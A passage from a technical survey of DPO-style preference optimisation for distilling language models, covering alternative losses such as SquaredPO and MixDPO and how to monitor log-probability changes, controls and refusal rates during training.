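ACPO also produced better outputs in this experiment. POPE tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in an image. The 14B model scored 88.5 before the preference stage, 86.9 after DPO, 89.0 after DPO-Shift and 89.2 after ACPO. The 8B model scored 86.9 after both DPO and DPO-Shift, and 89.3 after ACPO. On a test of instruction following, the 14B model's score rose from 0.48 to 0.50 with DPO and to 0.57 with ACPO. When Huang and colleagues fixed the factor at 1, the gain on POPE disappeared. The dataset is private, however, and it is unclear whether text-only students would benefit as much, since they have no image to disregard when they answer.

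### Replacing the penalty behind DPO

DPO's loss comes from an objective that penalises the student for departing from the reference model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the fall to the form of that penalty. Let $\rho=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which a response's probability has changed. A large family of penalties has the form

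$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(\rho),$$

where $f$ is now a function of $\rho$. The KL divergence is the case $f(\rho)=\rho\log\rho$. Each suitable $f$ leads to a loss like DPO's, with $\beta f'(\rho)$ as the implicit reward and $f'$ as the derivative.

The penalty should cover all possible responses, but the loss contains only those in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to the dataset's responses. Under that weaker objective, the student can move probability to any other response without penalty. The function $\rho\log\rho$, where $\rho$ is a response's probability relative to the reference model, is lowest at $\rho=1/e\approx0.37$, so the penalty on a response in the dataset is lowest when its probability falls to 37% of the reference level. They show that an optimal solution cuts the probability of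 every response in the dataset at least that far, provided that some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high.

They call this condition mild. In distillation, it would mean that some unrecorded response has as good a reward as the teacher's, but the data don't determine the rewards of unrecorded responses. The theorem also guarantees only a fall of 1 in log-probability, while the average falls in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* were several times larger.

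To avoid the problem, the lowest point of $f$ has to be at $\rho=1$ or above. Pipano and colleagues prove that this is necessary but not that it is sufficient. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(\rho)=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2$, whose lowest point is exactly 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\frac{\log\rho_+}{\rho_+}-\beta\frac{\log\rho_-}{\rho_-}\right)\right]$$

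Dividing by $\rho$ makes the reward change much more when a response's log-probability falls than when it rises. The next table shows the implicit reward divided by $\beta$ for different changes in log-probability.

| Change in log-probability | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| SquaredPO | −742 | −60 | −2.7 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Pipano and colleagues interpret the division as a $\beta$ that grows when a response becomes less likely and so resists a further fall. But the table also shows a limit on gains, because the reward for the chosen response is highest when its log-probability has risen by 1 and is lower for larger rises.

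SquaredPO's loss also reaches a low value after the log-probabilities change very little. With $\beta$ at 0.01, as in the experiments, DPO's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 only when the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities widens by 100. SquaredPO's loss reaches 0.313 when the rejected response's log-probability falls by about 3.4 and the chosen one's stays the same. Some of SquaredPO's protection may therefore come from the training signal ending early, and not from any special treatment of the chosen response.

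### SquaredPO against DPO

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four passes, updating a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They also tested χPO, an earlier loss from the same family whose $f$ is lowest at 0.57. GPT-4 compared 512 summaries with those of the untrained model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries.

| Passes | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
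|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Unlike SquaredPO, DPO seriously damaged the model after the first pass. However, an unchanged model would score 50%, so SquaredPO preserved the original quality but improved it little. After one pass, the two methods were about equal on general benchmarks. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 29.6 for DPO and 29.2 for SquaredPO, and both scored 7.92 on MT-Bench.

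Both losses made the chosen summaries less likely, but SquaredPO lowered their probability much less. Pipano and colleagues also found that, of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass of DPO, 99.6% lost more in every later pass, compared with 4.2% for SquaredPO. With Qwen2-0.5B on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.6% for DPO and 1.6% for SquaredPO. The difference between the two DPO figures suggests that how often responses keep losing probability depends heavily on the model and data.

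The experiments used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which might have hurt SquaredPO's results in the first pass. These settings also make DPO's later collapse harder to interpret, because a $\beta$ of 0.01 lets the student move very far from the reference model. A DPO run with a larger $\beta$, or one that stopped after the first pass, would be a natural alternative to SquaredPO. For distillation with a single pass, these results give little reason to switch from DPO.

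### Matching a reward model

Another option is to give the gap a definite size. Fisch and colleagues, in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, start from a separate reward model $r^*$ and train the student's implicit rewards to reproduce its differences:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r^*(x,y^+)-r^*(x,y^-)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)+\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)^2\Big]$$

Unlike DPO's loss, this loss is lowest at a finite gap. If the reward model scores the teacher's response only slightly higher than the student's, a small change reaches that minimum, and widening the gap further increases the loss. This should limit the damage from long training on such pairs.

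Like DPO, it doesn't determine how high either probability is, so if the reward model gives a difference of 1, the loss is zero for both students in the earlier example. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Cal-DPO calibrates the implicit reward itself to stop the chosen response's reward from declining.

### Imitating only the close pairs

MixDPO decides pair by pair whether to use a preference loss at all. Pang and colleagues measure a pair's difficulty by the difference between the scores that a judge model gave the two responses. If the difference is at least 0.5, they use DPO. For closer pairs, the loss is

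$$-\frac{1}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

The model trains on the clearest pairs first and finishes by imitating the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. The reasoning is that similar responses cause the most displacement under DPO, but the better of the two can still be worth imitating.

In the main test, Llama-3-8B was trained on UltraFeedback after an imitation stage on other data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the table shows the trained model's win percentage.

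| Training | Wins, corrected for length | Wins, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the preference stage | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPO with an imitation term | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| DPOP | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 |

The three losses designed to protect the chosen response did far worse than plain DPO, and filtering the pairs by CHES score did slightly worse than DPO. Pang and colleagues don't report how they set the weights of the added terms. A weight that is too large can keep the gap small, as in the worked example, so poorly chosen weights may partly explain the low scores.

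The chosen responses are another likely reason. When Pang and colleagues trained the model only to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen responses, its length-corrected score was 0.3, far below where it started. Those responses come from many models of mixed quality, so a loss that raises their probability is unlikely to help. Responses from one strong teacher should be better imitation targets. In the programming experiments of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, continued imitation of GPT-4o's solutions did no such damage. The table is therefore evidence against protecting the chosen responses in ordinary preference data, but much weaker evidence about protecting a teacher's responses.

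MixDPO's advantage is less secure than it appears from the table. On Arena-Hard, the same Llama model scored 16.6 with MixDPO and 20.4 with DPO. With Mistral 7B, MixDPO led on AlpacaEval by 7.7 to 5.1 and was level on Arena-Hard. The drop from 36.7 to 14.4 after the length correction also shows that much of the uncorrected gain came from longer answers.

The method is sensitive to the boundary between clear and close pairs. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the corrected score to 6.5, below DPO's. In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth to imitate errors in the judge's scores, and the result dropped to 8.7. The explanation based on similar responses also has a problem, because the pairs with close scores tended to be less alike than the others by the embedding measure they used. They attribute this to the embedding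 model, but they don't report chosen log-probabilities, which could show whether MixDPO prevented displacement.

Such comparisons are also less reliable because they involve many methods and noisy benchmarks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li that tested 20 variants of DPO. After correction for the number of comparisons, none did better than the original.

### When the teacher's probabilities are available

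The methods above need only the teacher's text. If the trainer can run the teacher, its probabilities can enter the loss too, which is the purpose of Zhang and colleagues' daDPO, or distribution-aware DPO. A direct way to include them is to add a second penalty to the objective behind DPO, for departing from the teacher's distribution $\pi_T$. The steps that led to the DPO loss then give each response the implicit reward

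$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_T(y\mid x)}.$$

Suppose the teacher gives its own response a log-probability of −60 and the student's response −120, and both weights are 0.05. The student starts at −100 and −85. The gap between the implicit rewards is then

$$0.05\times\big[(-100+60)-(-85+120)\big]=-3.75,$$

where DPO would start from zero. The training signal is almost twice as strong at the start, and it lasts longer because the student first has to close this deficit. A pair on which the teacher has only a weak preference would start much closer to zero. The teacher's probabilities thus tell the loss how much each pair matters.

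Adding a teacher term to the gap doesn't protect the teacher's response. The gap is −2.75 both for the student that raised this response's probability and for the student that lowered it. The teacher and the recorded responses stay fixed during training, so the teacher's part of the gap is a constant, and the gradients for the two responses keep equal weights. The same applies to teacher value-based knowledge distillation (TVKD), which adds a reward based on the value the teacher assigns to partial responses. Such a constant can change the size of a step, but for a single pair the step has the same direction as in DPO.

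A trainer who wants the teacher's probabilities to hold the student in place can use them in the imitation term instead. At each position of the chosen response, the student then learns the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens:

$$-\sum_t\sum_v\pi_T(v\mid x,y^+_{<t})\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y^+_{<t})$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives the recorded word a probability of 0.6 and a synonym 0.4, this term is lowest when the student gives them the same probabilities. A student that had given the recorded word 0.8 would lower that to 0.6. This would make the exact response less likely but bring the student closer to the teacher. Ordinary imitation would push the recorded word's probability towards 1. The two models need the same vocabulary for this comparison, or the trainer has to map one model's tokens to the other's.

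### Which remedy suits which situation

| Situation | Remedy to try | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A strong teacher wrote every chosen response, and each is worth copying | DPO with an imitation term | It limits the gap, so its weight needs tuning |
| The probability only has to stay near its starting level | DPOP | A larger fall in the rejected response can offset the penalty |
| The two responses share most of their text | Token weights such as GAW-PO's, or DPO-Shift | DPO-Shift with $f$ near 1 may slow the fall without stopping it |
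| Training makes several passes over the same pairs | SquaredPO | A larger $\beta$ or fewer passes of DPO may do as well |
| A judge scored many pairs as near-ties | MixDPO | The gains depend strongly on the threshold |
| A reliable reward model exists | Reward matching | It limits the gap but not a shared fall |
| The teacher's token probabilities are available | An imitation term on its whole distribution | Teacher and student need matching vocabularies |
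| The chosen responses are of mixed quality | Plain DPO | Their probability will probably fall |

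## Monitoring the run and judging the student

Some fall in the probability of the teacher's responses is normal, so a trainer needs other evidence to tell a healthy run from a damaged one. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses one line of algebra to explain why a fall is expected.

### Why some fall is expected

Take responses that the reference model itself writes, and average the change in their log-probability from the reference model to the trained one:

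$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Any training that changes the model's distribution therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and training moves their probabilities from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2. The average change is

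$$0.6\log\frac{0.8}{0.6}+0.4\log\frac{0.2}{0.4}=0.173-0.277\approx-0.10.$$

If A is the better response, the model has improved even though the average log-probability has fallen. Moving 0.2 of probability from B to A raised A's probability by a third and cut B's in half. Log-probabilities depend on proportional changes, so B's fell by more than A's rose.

A trainer monitors the log-probability of the chosen responses, which were written by the teacher rather than the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues connect these responses to the reference model's own samples through the common practice of first training the student to imitate the chosen responses. If the student has matched its teacher exactly, the teacher's responses are typical samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability has to fall, as it does for the reference model's own samples.

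No real student matches its teacher exactly. If $T$ is the teacher's distribution, the average change for the teacher's responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim T}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The average can rise by at most $\mathrm{KL}(T\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the distance from the teacher that remained after imitation, so a thorough imitation stage leaves little room for a rise. By the same equation, a fall means exactly that the student's distribution has moved further from the teacher's. This is bad if the aim was to copy the teacher, but it can also happen because the student has dropped the teacher's weaker answers.

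The argument weakens when the trainer keeps only correct responses, because these are not a representative sample of what the teacher writes. Suppose the student has matched a teacher that solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. If the preference stage moved all the probability of wrong responses to the correct ones, in proportion to their current probabilities, each correct response would gain $\log(1/0.6)=0.51$ in log-probability. The log-probability of the kept responses therefore need not fall, but the possible rise is small unless the teacher is usually wrong. If the teacher succeeded in only 10% of attempts, the gain would be 2.3.

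The programming experiments in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, which used tested solutions, are an example of this case. After imitation, the 14B student still failed about 40% of held-out problems. It had clearly not matched the chosen responses, so the KL argument did not require their log-probabilities to fall.

Rafailov and colleagues tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR summaries. After an imitation stage, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected summaries both declined while the gap between them grew. Without that stage, the average implicit reward had no clear trend, and the reward for the chosen summaries stayed above zero. These results fit the argument, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Razin and colleagues saw chosen responses become less likely in single-token experiments that skipped imitation. The argument also doesn't limit how far the log-probability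 can fall. Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), cites the argument as showing that DPO inevitably makes the chosen response less likely, but the original claim applies only when the reference model was trained on the chosen responses.

### What to record

The loss and the margin say little about the student's quality. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work by Zhang and Ranganath in which a lower DPO loss did not necessarily bring a higher win rate. A more useful record contains:

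- the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, kept separate, both for the whole response and per token;
- the same values for held-out pairs that the student never trains on;
- the share of pairs whose chosen response is at least as likely as it was at the start;
- the student's own responses to a fixed set of prompts, saved at several points in the run.

Held-out pairs matter because the KL argument concerns fresh responses. A student can memorise the responses it trains on, so the log-probability of the chosen responses may rise on training pairs while it falls on held-out ones. If the two log-probabilities diverge, the trainer can suspect memorisation.

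The share of pairs guards against a misleading average. Yang and colleagues plotted the distribution of log-probabilities on their test set before and after DPO. The average fell, the group of most likely responses shrank sharply, and some other parts of the distribution grew. A few percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, would show most of this with almost no extra computation.

When both responses in a pair become less likely, the probability goes to responses outside the pairs, as *Rethinking DPO* notes. Measurements on the pairs don't cover those responses, so sampling the model's outputs is the way to see where the probability went. Reading a few dozen samples will usually reveal repeated phrases, answers that keep getting longer or replies that don't address the question.

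*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) proposes two further measurements, both taken from the ten most probable next tokens at each position. One is the entropy of their probabilities, which is high when the tokens are about equally likely and low when one is much more likely than the rest. The other is their total probability.

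Suppose the chosen response's next token starts with a probability of 0.7 and two alternatives have 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.16 bits. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy rises to 1.49 bits. If they then change to 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, it falls to 0.75 bits. The chosen token becomes less likely in both steps, but another token overtakes it only in the second. Shi and colleagues therefore treat falling entropy as a warning sign, especially when it follows a rise. Squeezing should also lower entropy, because it concentrates probability on a few tokens.

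A fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens indicates the opposite problem, in which the student spreads probability over unlikely tokens. This makes its text more random and can cause it to switch languages mid-answer. The paper reports that both signs reliably accompany declining performance.

Shi and colleagues' main experiments also show why the chosen log-probability is a poor target. They trained two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two other margin-based losses at six settings each. Every 50 steps, they measured the average log-probability per token on held-out pairs. They also used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

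Higher chosen log-probabilities did not consistently come with better answers. A curve fitted the data better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by about a quarter at both model sizes. The exact figure means little, because a curve always fits at least as well as a line and many of the points come from the same training runs. In the DPO runs, very wide gaps between chosen and rejected responses came with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. Models with higher chosen log-probabilities tended to recall facts better, while those with slightly lower ones tended to produce more varied output and do better on new prompts. The UltraFeedback responses in these tests came from many models, so the best chosen log-probability could be higher when all the responses come from a single strong teacher.

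### Reading a fall

The next table shows invented values for one pair, with a chosen response of 250 tokens, a rejected response of 300 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$. The typical token probability is the exponential of the average log-probability per token.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, whole response | −22.5 | −29.5 |
| Chosen, per token | −0.090 | −0.118 |
| Chosen, typical token probability | 0.914 | 0.889 |
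| Rejected, whole response | −45.0 | −75.0 |
| Rejected, per token | −0.150 | −0.250 |
| Rejected, typical token probability | 0.861 | 0.779 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.096 |

The chosen response has become $e^7$, or about 1,100, times less likely. But the student would have written this exact text only about once in six billion attempts before the preference stage, so nobody using the student would have noticed the difference.

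The per-token figure is closer to what a user would experience. Suppose the student sees the teacher's text up to each of the 250 positions and samples the next token. If every token had the typical probability, the student would differ from the teacher at about 22 positions before the preference stage and 28 afterwards. Many of those differences would be harmless changes of wording.

An average per token can hide a serious change at a single position. The same fall of 7 in log-probability could come from one token whose probability dropped from 0.914 to 0.0008 while the other 249 stayed the same. At that position, the student would almost always write something else. This is harmless if the token begins a sentence that could open in many ways, but probably harmful if it is the "not" in "I will not help with that". It is therefore worth recording, for a sample of pairs, the tokens whose log-probability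 fell the most.

The changes in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* were about this size, and the average loss of probability did not track accuracy there. Lan gives a real example of a much larger change, for a pair of short solutions to a simple problem about a printer. Both solutions were correct, and a reward model scored them 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1.

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | −14.3 | −43.4 |
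| After DPO | −121.5 | −443.2 |

The chosen solution is a few sentences long. If that is about 120 tokens, its typical token probability fell from 0.89 to 0.36, so the student now writes even the easy parts differently. This could be a harmless change of style, and one pair isn't enough to tell. But Lan also shows answers to another prompt that were good before DPO and became verbose afterwards, with low reward scores. A fall of this size is a reason to read the outputs immediately.

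### Controls for judging the student

The student may improve during the preference stage simply because it trains on more of the teacher's text, whether or not the rejected responses help. The continued-imitation control measures the effect of that extra text alone. If DPO does no better than this control, the rejected responses have added nothing on the measured task.

Trying two or three learning rates for the control would make its comparison with DPO fairer. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the control was continued imitation with the same settings as DPO, including a learning rate one-tenth of that in the imitation stage. A rate that suits DPO may be too low for imitation, so the control may have learned less than it could have.

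Evaluating a student also requires several samples per problem. With one sample, a student that solves half the problems every time looks the same as a student that solves every problem half the time. With four samples, both still have an average success rate of 50%, but the first solves 50% of the problems at least once and the second solves about 94%. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* reports both measures, along with the result when the student always picks its most probable token.

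Comparing them helps identify what the preference stage changed. If the average rises while the share of problems solved at least once falls, the student has become more consistent on problems it could already solve but no longer solves some that it used to solve occasionally. If the average falls but the most probable answer stays as good, random sampling has become less reliable, and a lower sampling temperature may recover much of the loss.

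A net score also hides problems that the student used to solve and now fails. Some of these failures are due to chance. A student that solves a problem half the time will succeed on one attempt and fail on the next in a quarter of cases, even without training in between. A stricter count includes only problems that the student solved in all four samples before training and in none of the four afterwards. If an unchanged student solves a problem half the time, this happens in about 0.4% of cases. Continued imitation, which trains the student on the chosen responses alone, provides another baseline for how many problems switch between solved and failed.

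The same counts help in judging how far to trust a difference in score. If $a$ problems are newly solved and $b$ newly failed, the net gain is $a-b$ problems, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{a+b}$. With 350 newly solved and 247 newly failed out of 5,000, the gain is 2.1 percentage points with a standard error of 0.5. With 35 and 25 out of 500, the gain is 2 points with a standard error of 1.5, which could easily be chance. Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs, so if the result is close, the run should be repeated with different random seeds.

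Refusals need their own test, because a student can improve at programming or conversation while becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, even training meant to increase refusals reduced them. The test should use the same harmful requests before and after the preference stage, along with some harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a student that has started refusing too much. A hundred requests can reveal a collapse but not a small change, since a drop from 90 refusals to 84 could reasonably be due to chance.

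The trainer should also choose the checkpoint using prompts that are not in the final test. For example, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* chooses checkpoints on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and then tests on AlpacaEval.

### What the rejected responses contribute

Continued imitation can show that the rejected responses helped, but not when in training they did so. The negative-learning study examines this with a method it calls endpoint probing. It takes the final model's responses to a set of held-out prompts as endpoints, then goes back to earlier checkpoints and asks whether each part of the DPO update moved the model towards those responses. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the negative log-probability of the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the loss under examination, the score is

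$$\delta=\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}},\ \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big\rangle.$$

A positive score means a small training step on that part makes the final responses more likely. Because gradients add, the method can separately score the upward push on the chosen responses and the downward push on the rejected ones. The scores closely matched the changes that real single steps produced.

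The experiments trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with an imitation stage followed by two passes of DPO on UltraFeedback. On new UltraFeedback prompts, the chosen responses accounted for nearly all of Pythia's movement towards its final answers, and the rejected ones had no clear effect of this kind. The reversal of roles during training appeared on prompts from a different collection of requests for help, where the rejected responses pushed the model away from its final answers early in training and the chosen ones did so later.

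A part of the update that works against the final answers isn't necessarily harmful, since those answers may not be the best possible. To test this, the study removed each part while its score was negative, which meant training without the rejected responses early on and without the chosen responses later. Both changes lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval, so each part seems to usefully limit the other's effect. However, removing a part also changes the size of the whole update, and the study did not rescale what was left, so the change in size might also explain the lower win rates.

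The same reversal appeared when Qwen3-1.7B kept generating new pairs during training for a reward model to rank, so a fixed dataset is not the cause. In distillation where a teacher scores each token of the student's own text, by contrast, the downward pushes moved the student towards its final answers throughout the run, while the upward pushes moved it away from them near the end. The study suggests that a teacher may give the downward pushes a steadier direction, but the distillation result comes from a single run of 211 updates with a teacher no larger than its student.

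These results led to a variant of DPO that starts by training only on the chosen responses and gradually transfers the weight to the rejected ones:

$$\mathcal{L}=2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+}+2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ raises the probability of the chosen responses, $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ lowers the probability of the rejected ones, and $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 during training. Once $\lambda_t$ reaches 1, nothing in the loss directly raises the probability of the teacher's response, yet the variant still beat plain DPO. A judge compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO. With Qwen3-1.7B, it preferred the trained model's answers 72.1% of the time for plain DPO and 83.6% to 87.9% for several versions of the new schedule. With Llama3-8B, the figures were 67.1% for plain DPO and 69.5% to 77.5% for the new schedule.

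The win rates aren't corrected for length, so longer answers could explain part of the gain. The Qwen runs also used a learning rate a hundred times that of *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, which may have made plain DPO easy to beat. The finding about timing still suggests that an early checkpoint may not show what the rejected responses will eventually contribute, and that a test on prompts close to the training data may miss their contribution altogether. It therefore helps to test more than one checkpoint and to include prompts from another source.

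### Deciding what to change

The student should be judged mainly by the comparison with continued imitation, the refusal test and a reading of the samples. The log-probabilities help explain a bad result, but they shouldn't be used to reject a student that does well on those three checks.

| Task score compared with continued imitation | Other readings | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Samples read normally and refusals are steady | None, even if most chosen responses became less likely |
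| Higher | The student refuses fewer harmful requests | Different pairs for safety prompts |
| Higher at mid-run, then falling | Chosen log-probabilities keep falling, or top-ten entropy turns downward | An earlier checkpoint, then a different loss |
| No higher | Samples read normally and the fall per token is small | Different pairs |
| Lower | The fall per token is large and samples are repetitive or incoherent, though the pairs look sound | A different loss |
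| No higher after these changes | Any | Drop the preference stage |

The table has no threshold for the fall itself because the significance of a fall depends on the response's length and the task. A fall of 7 is much larger per token over 20 tokens than over 2,000, and the same change per token can reflect only a change in wording in conversation but an error in a program.

If the samples look normal but the score hasn't improved, changing the pairs is a better first step than changing the loss. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the source of the rejected responses affected accuracy more than a protective loss did. The trainer can start by using a smaller model's wrong answers as the rejected responses. If the student lacks some good behaviour, the chosen responses need checking too. Pan and colleagues note that DPO does not directly make a good response more likely if nothing like it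 appears in the pairs. For example, a new loss is unlikely to make a student start checking its arithmetic if the teacher's responses never show this.

Lower refusal rates also suggest a problem with the preference pairs. The trainer should check whether the pairs for harmful requests often contain two refusals, and replace those that do with pairs in which only the chosen response refuses. The trainer should then rerun the refusal test on the student, since the new pairs may not fix the problem.

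A different loss makes sense when the pairs are sound but the student's text deteriorates. An earlier checkpoint, a lower learning rate and a larger $\beta$ are worth trying first, because they need no new code and may be enough. If the damage comes from near-ties, such as Lan's two correct solutions, the loss can push down the rejected response according to how much worse it is. Lan's method, MaPPO, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by the difference between the two reward scores. With MaPPO, the chosen solution's log-probability on the printer problem ended at −10.4, slightly higher than at the start.

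If the student gave the teacher's responses very low probability from the beginning, as the weakest student models did in Tiwari and colleagues' work, the trainer should return to the imitation stage and train for longer or on easier responses. New pairs or a new loss would not fix the cause.

If the student still does no better than the continued-imitation model, the trainer should use the continued-imitation model. Training it requires no rejected responses or reference model, and each step processes one response per prompt instead of two.
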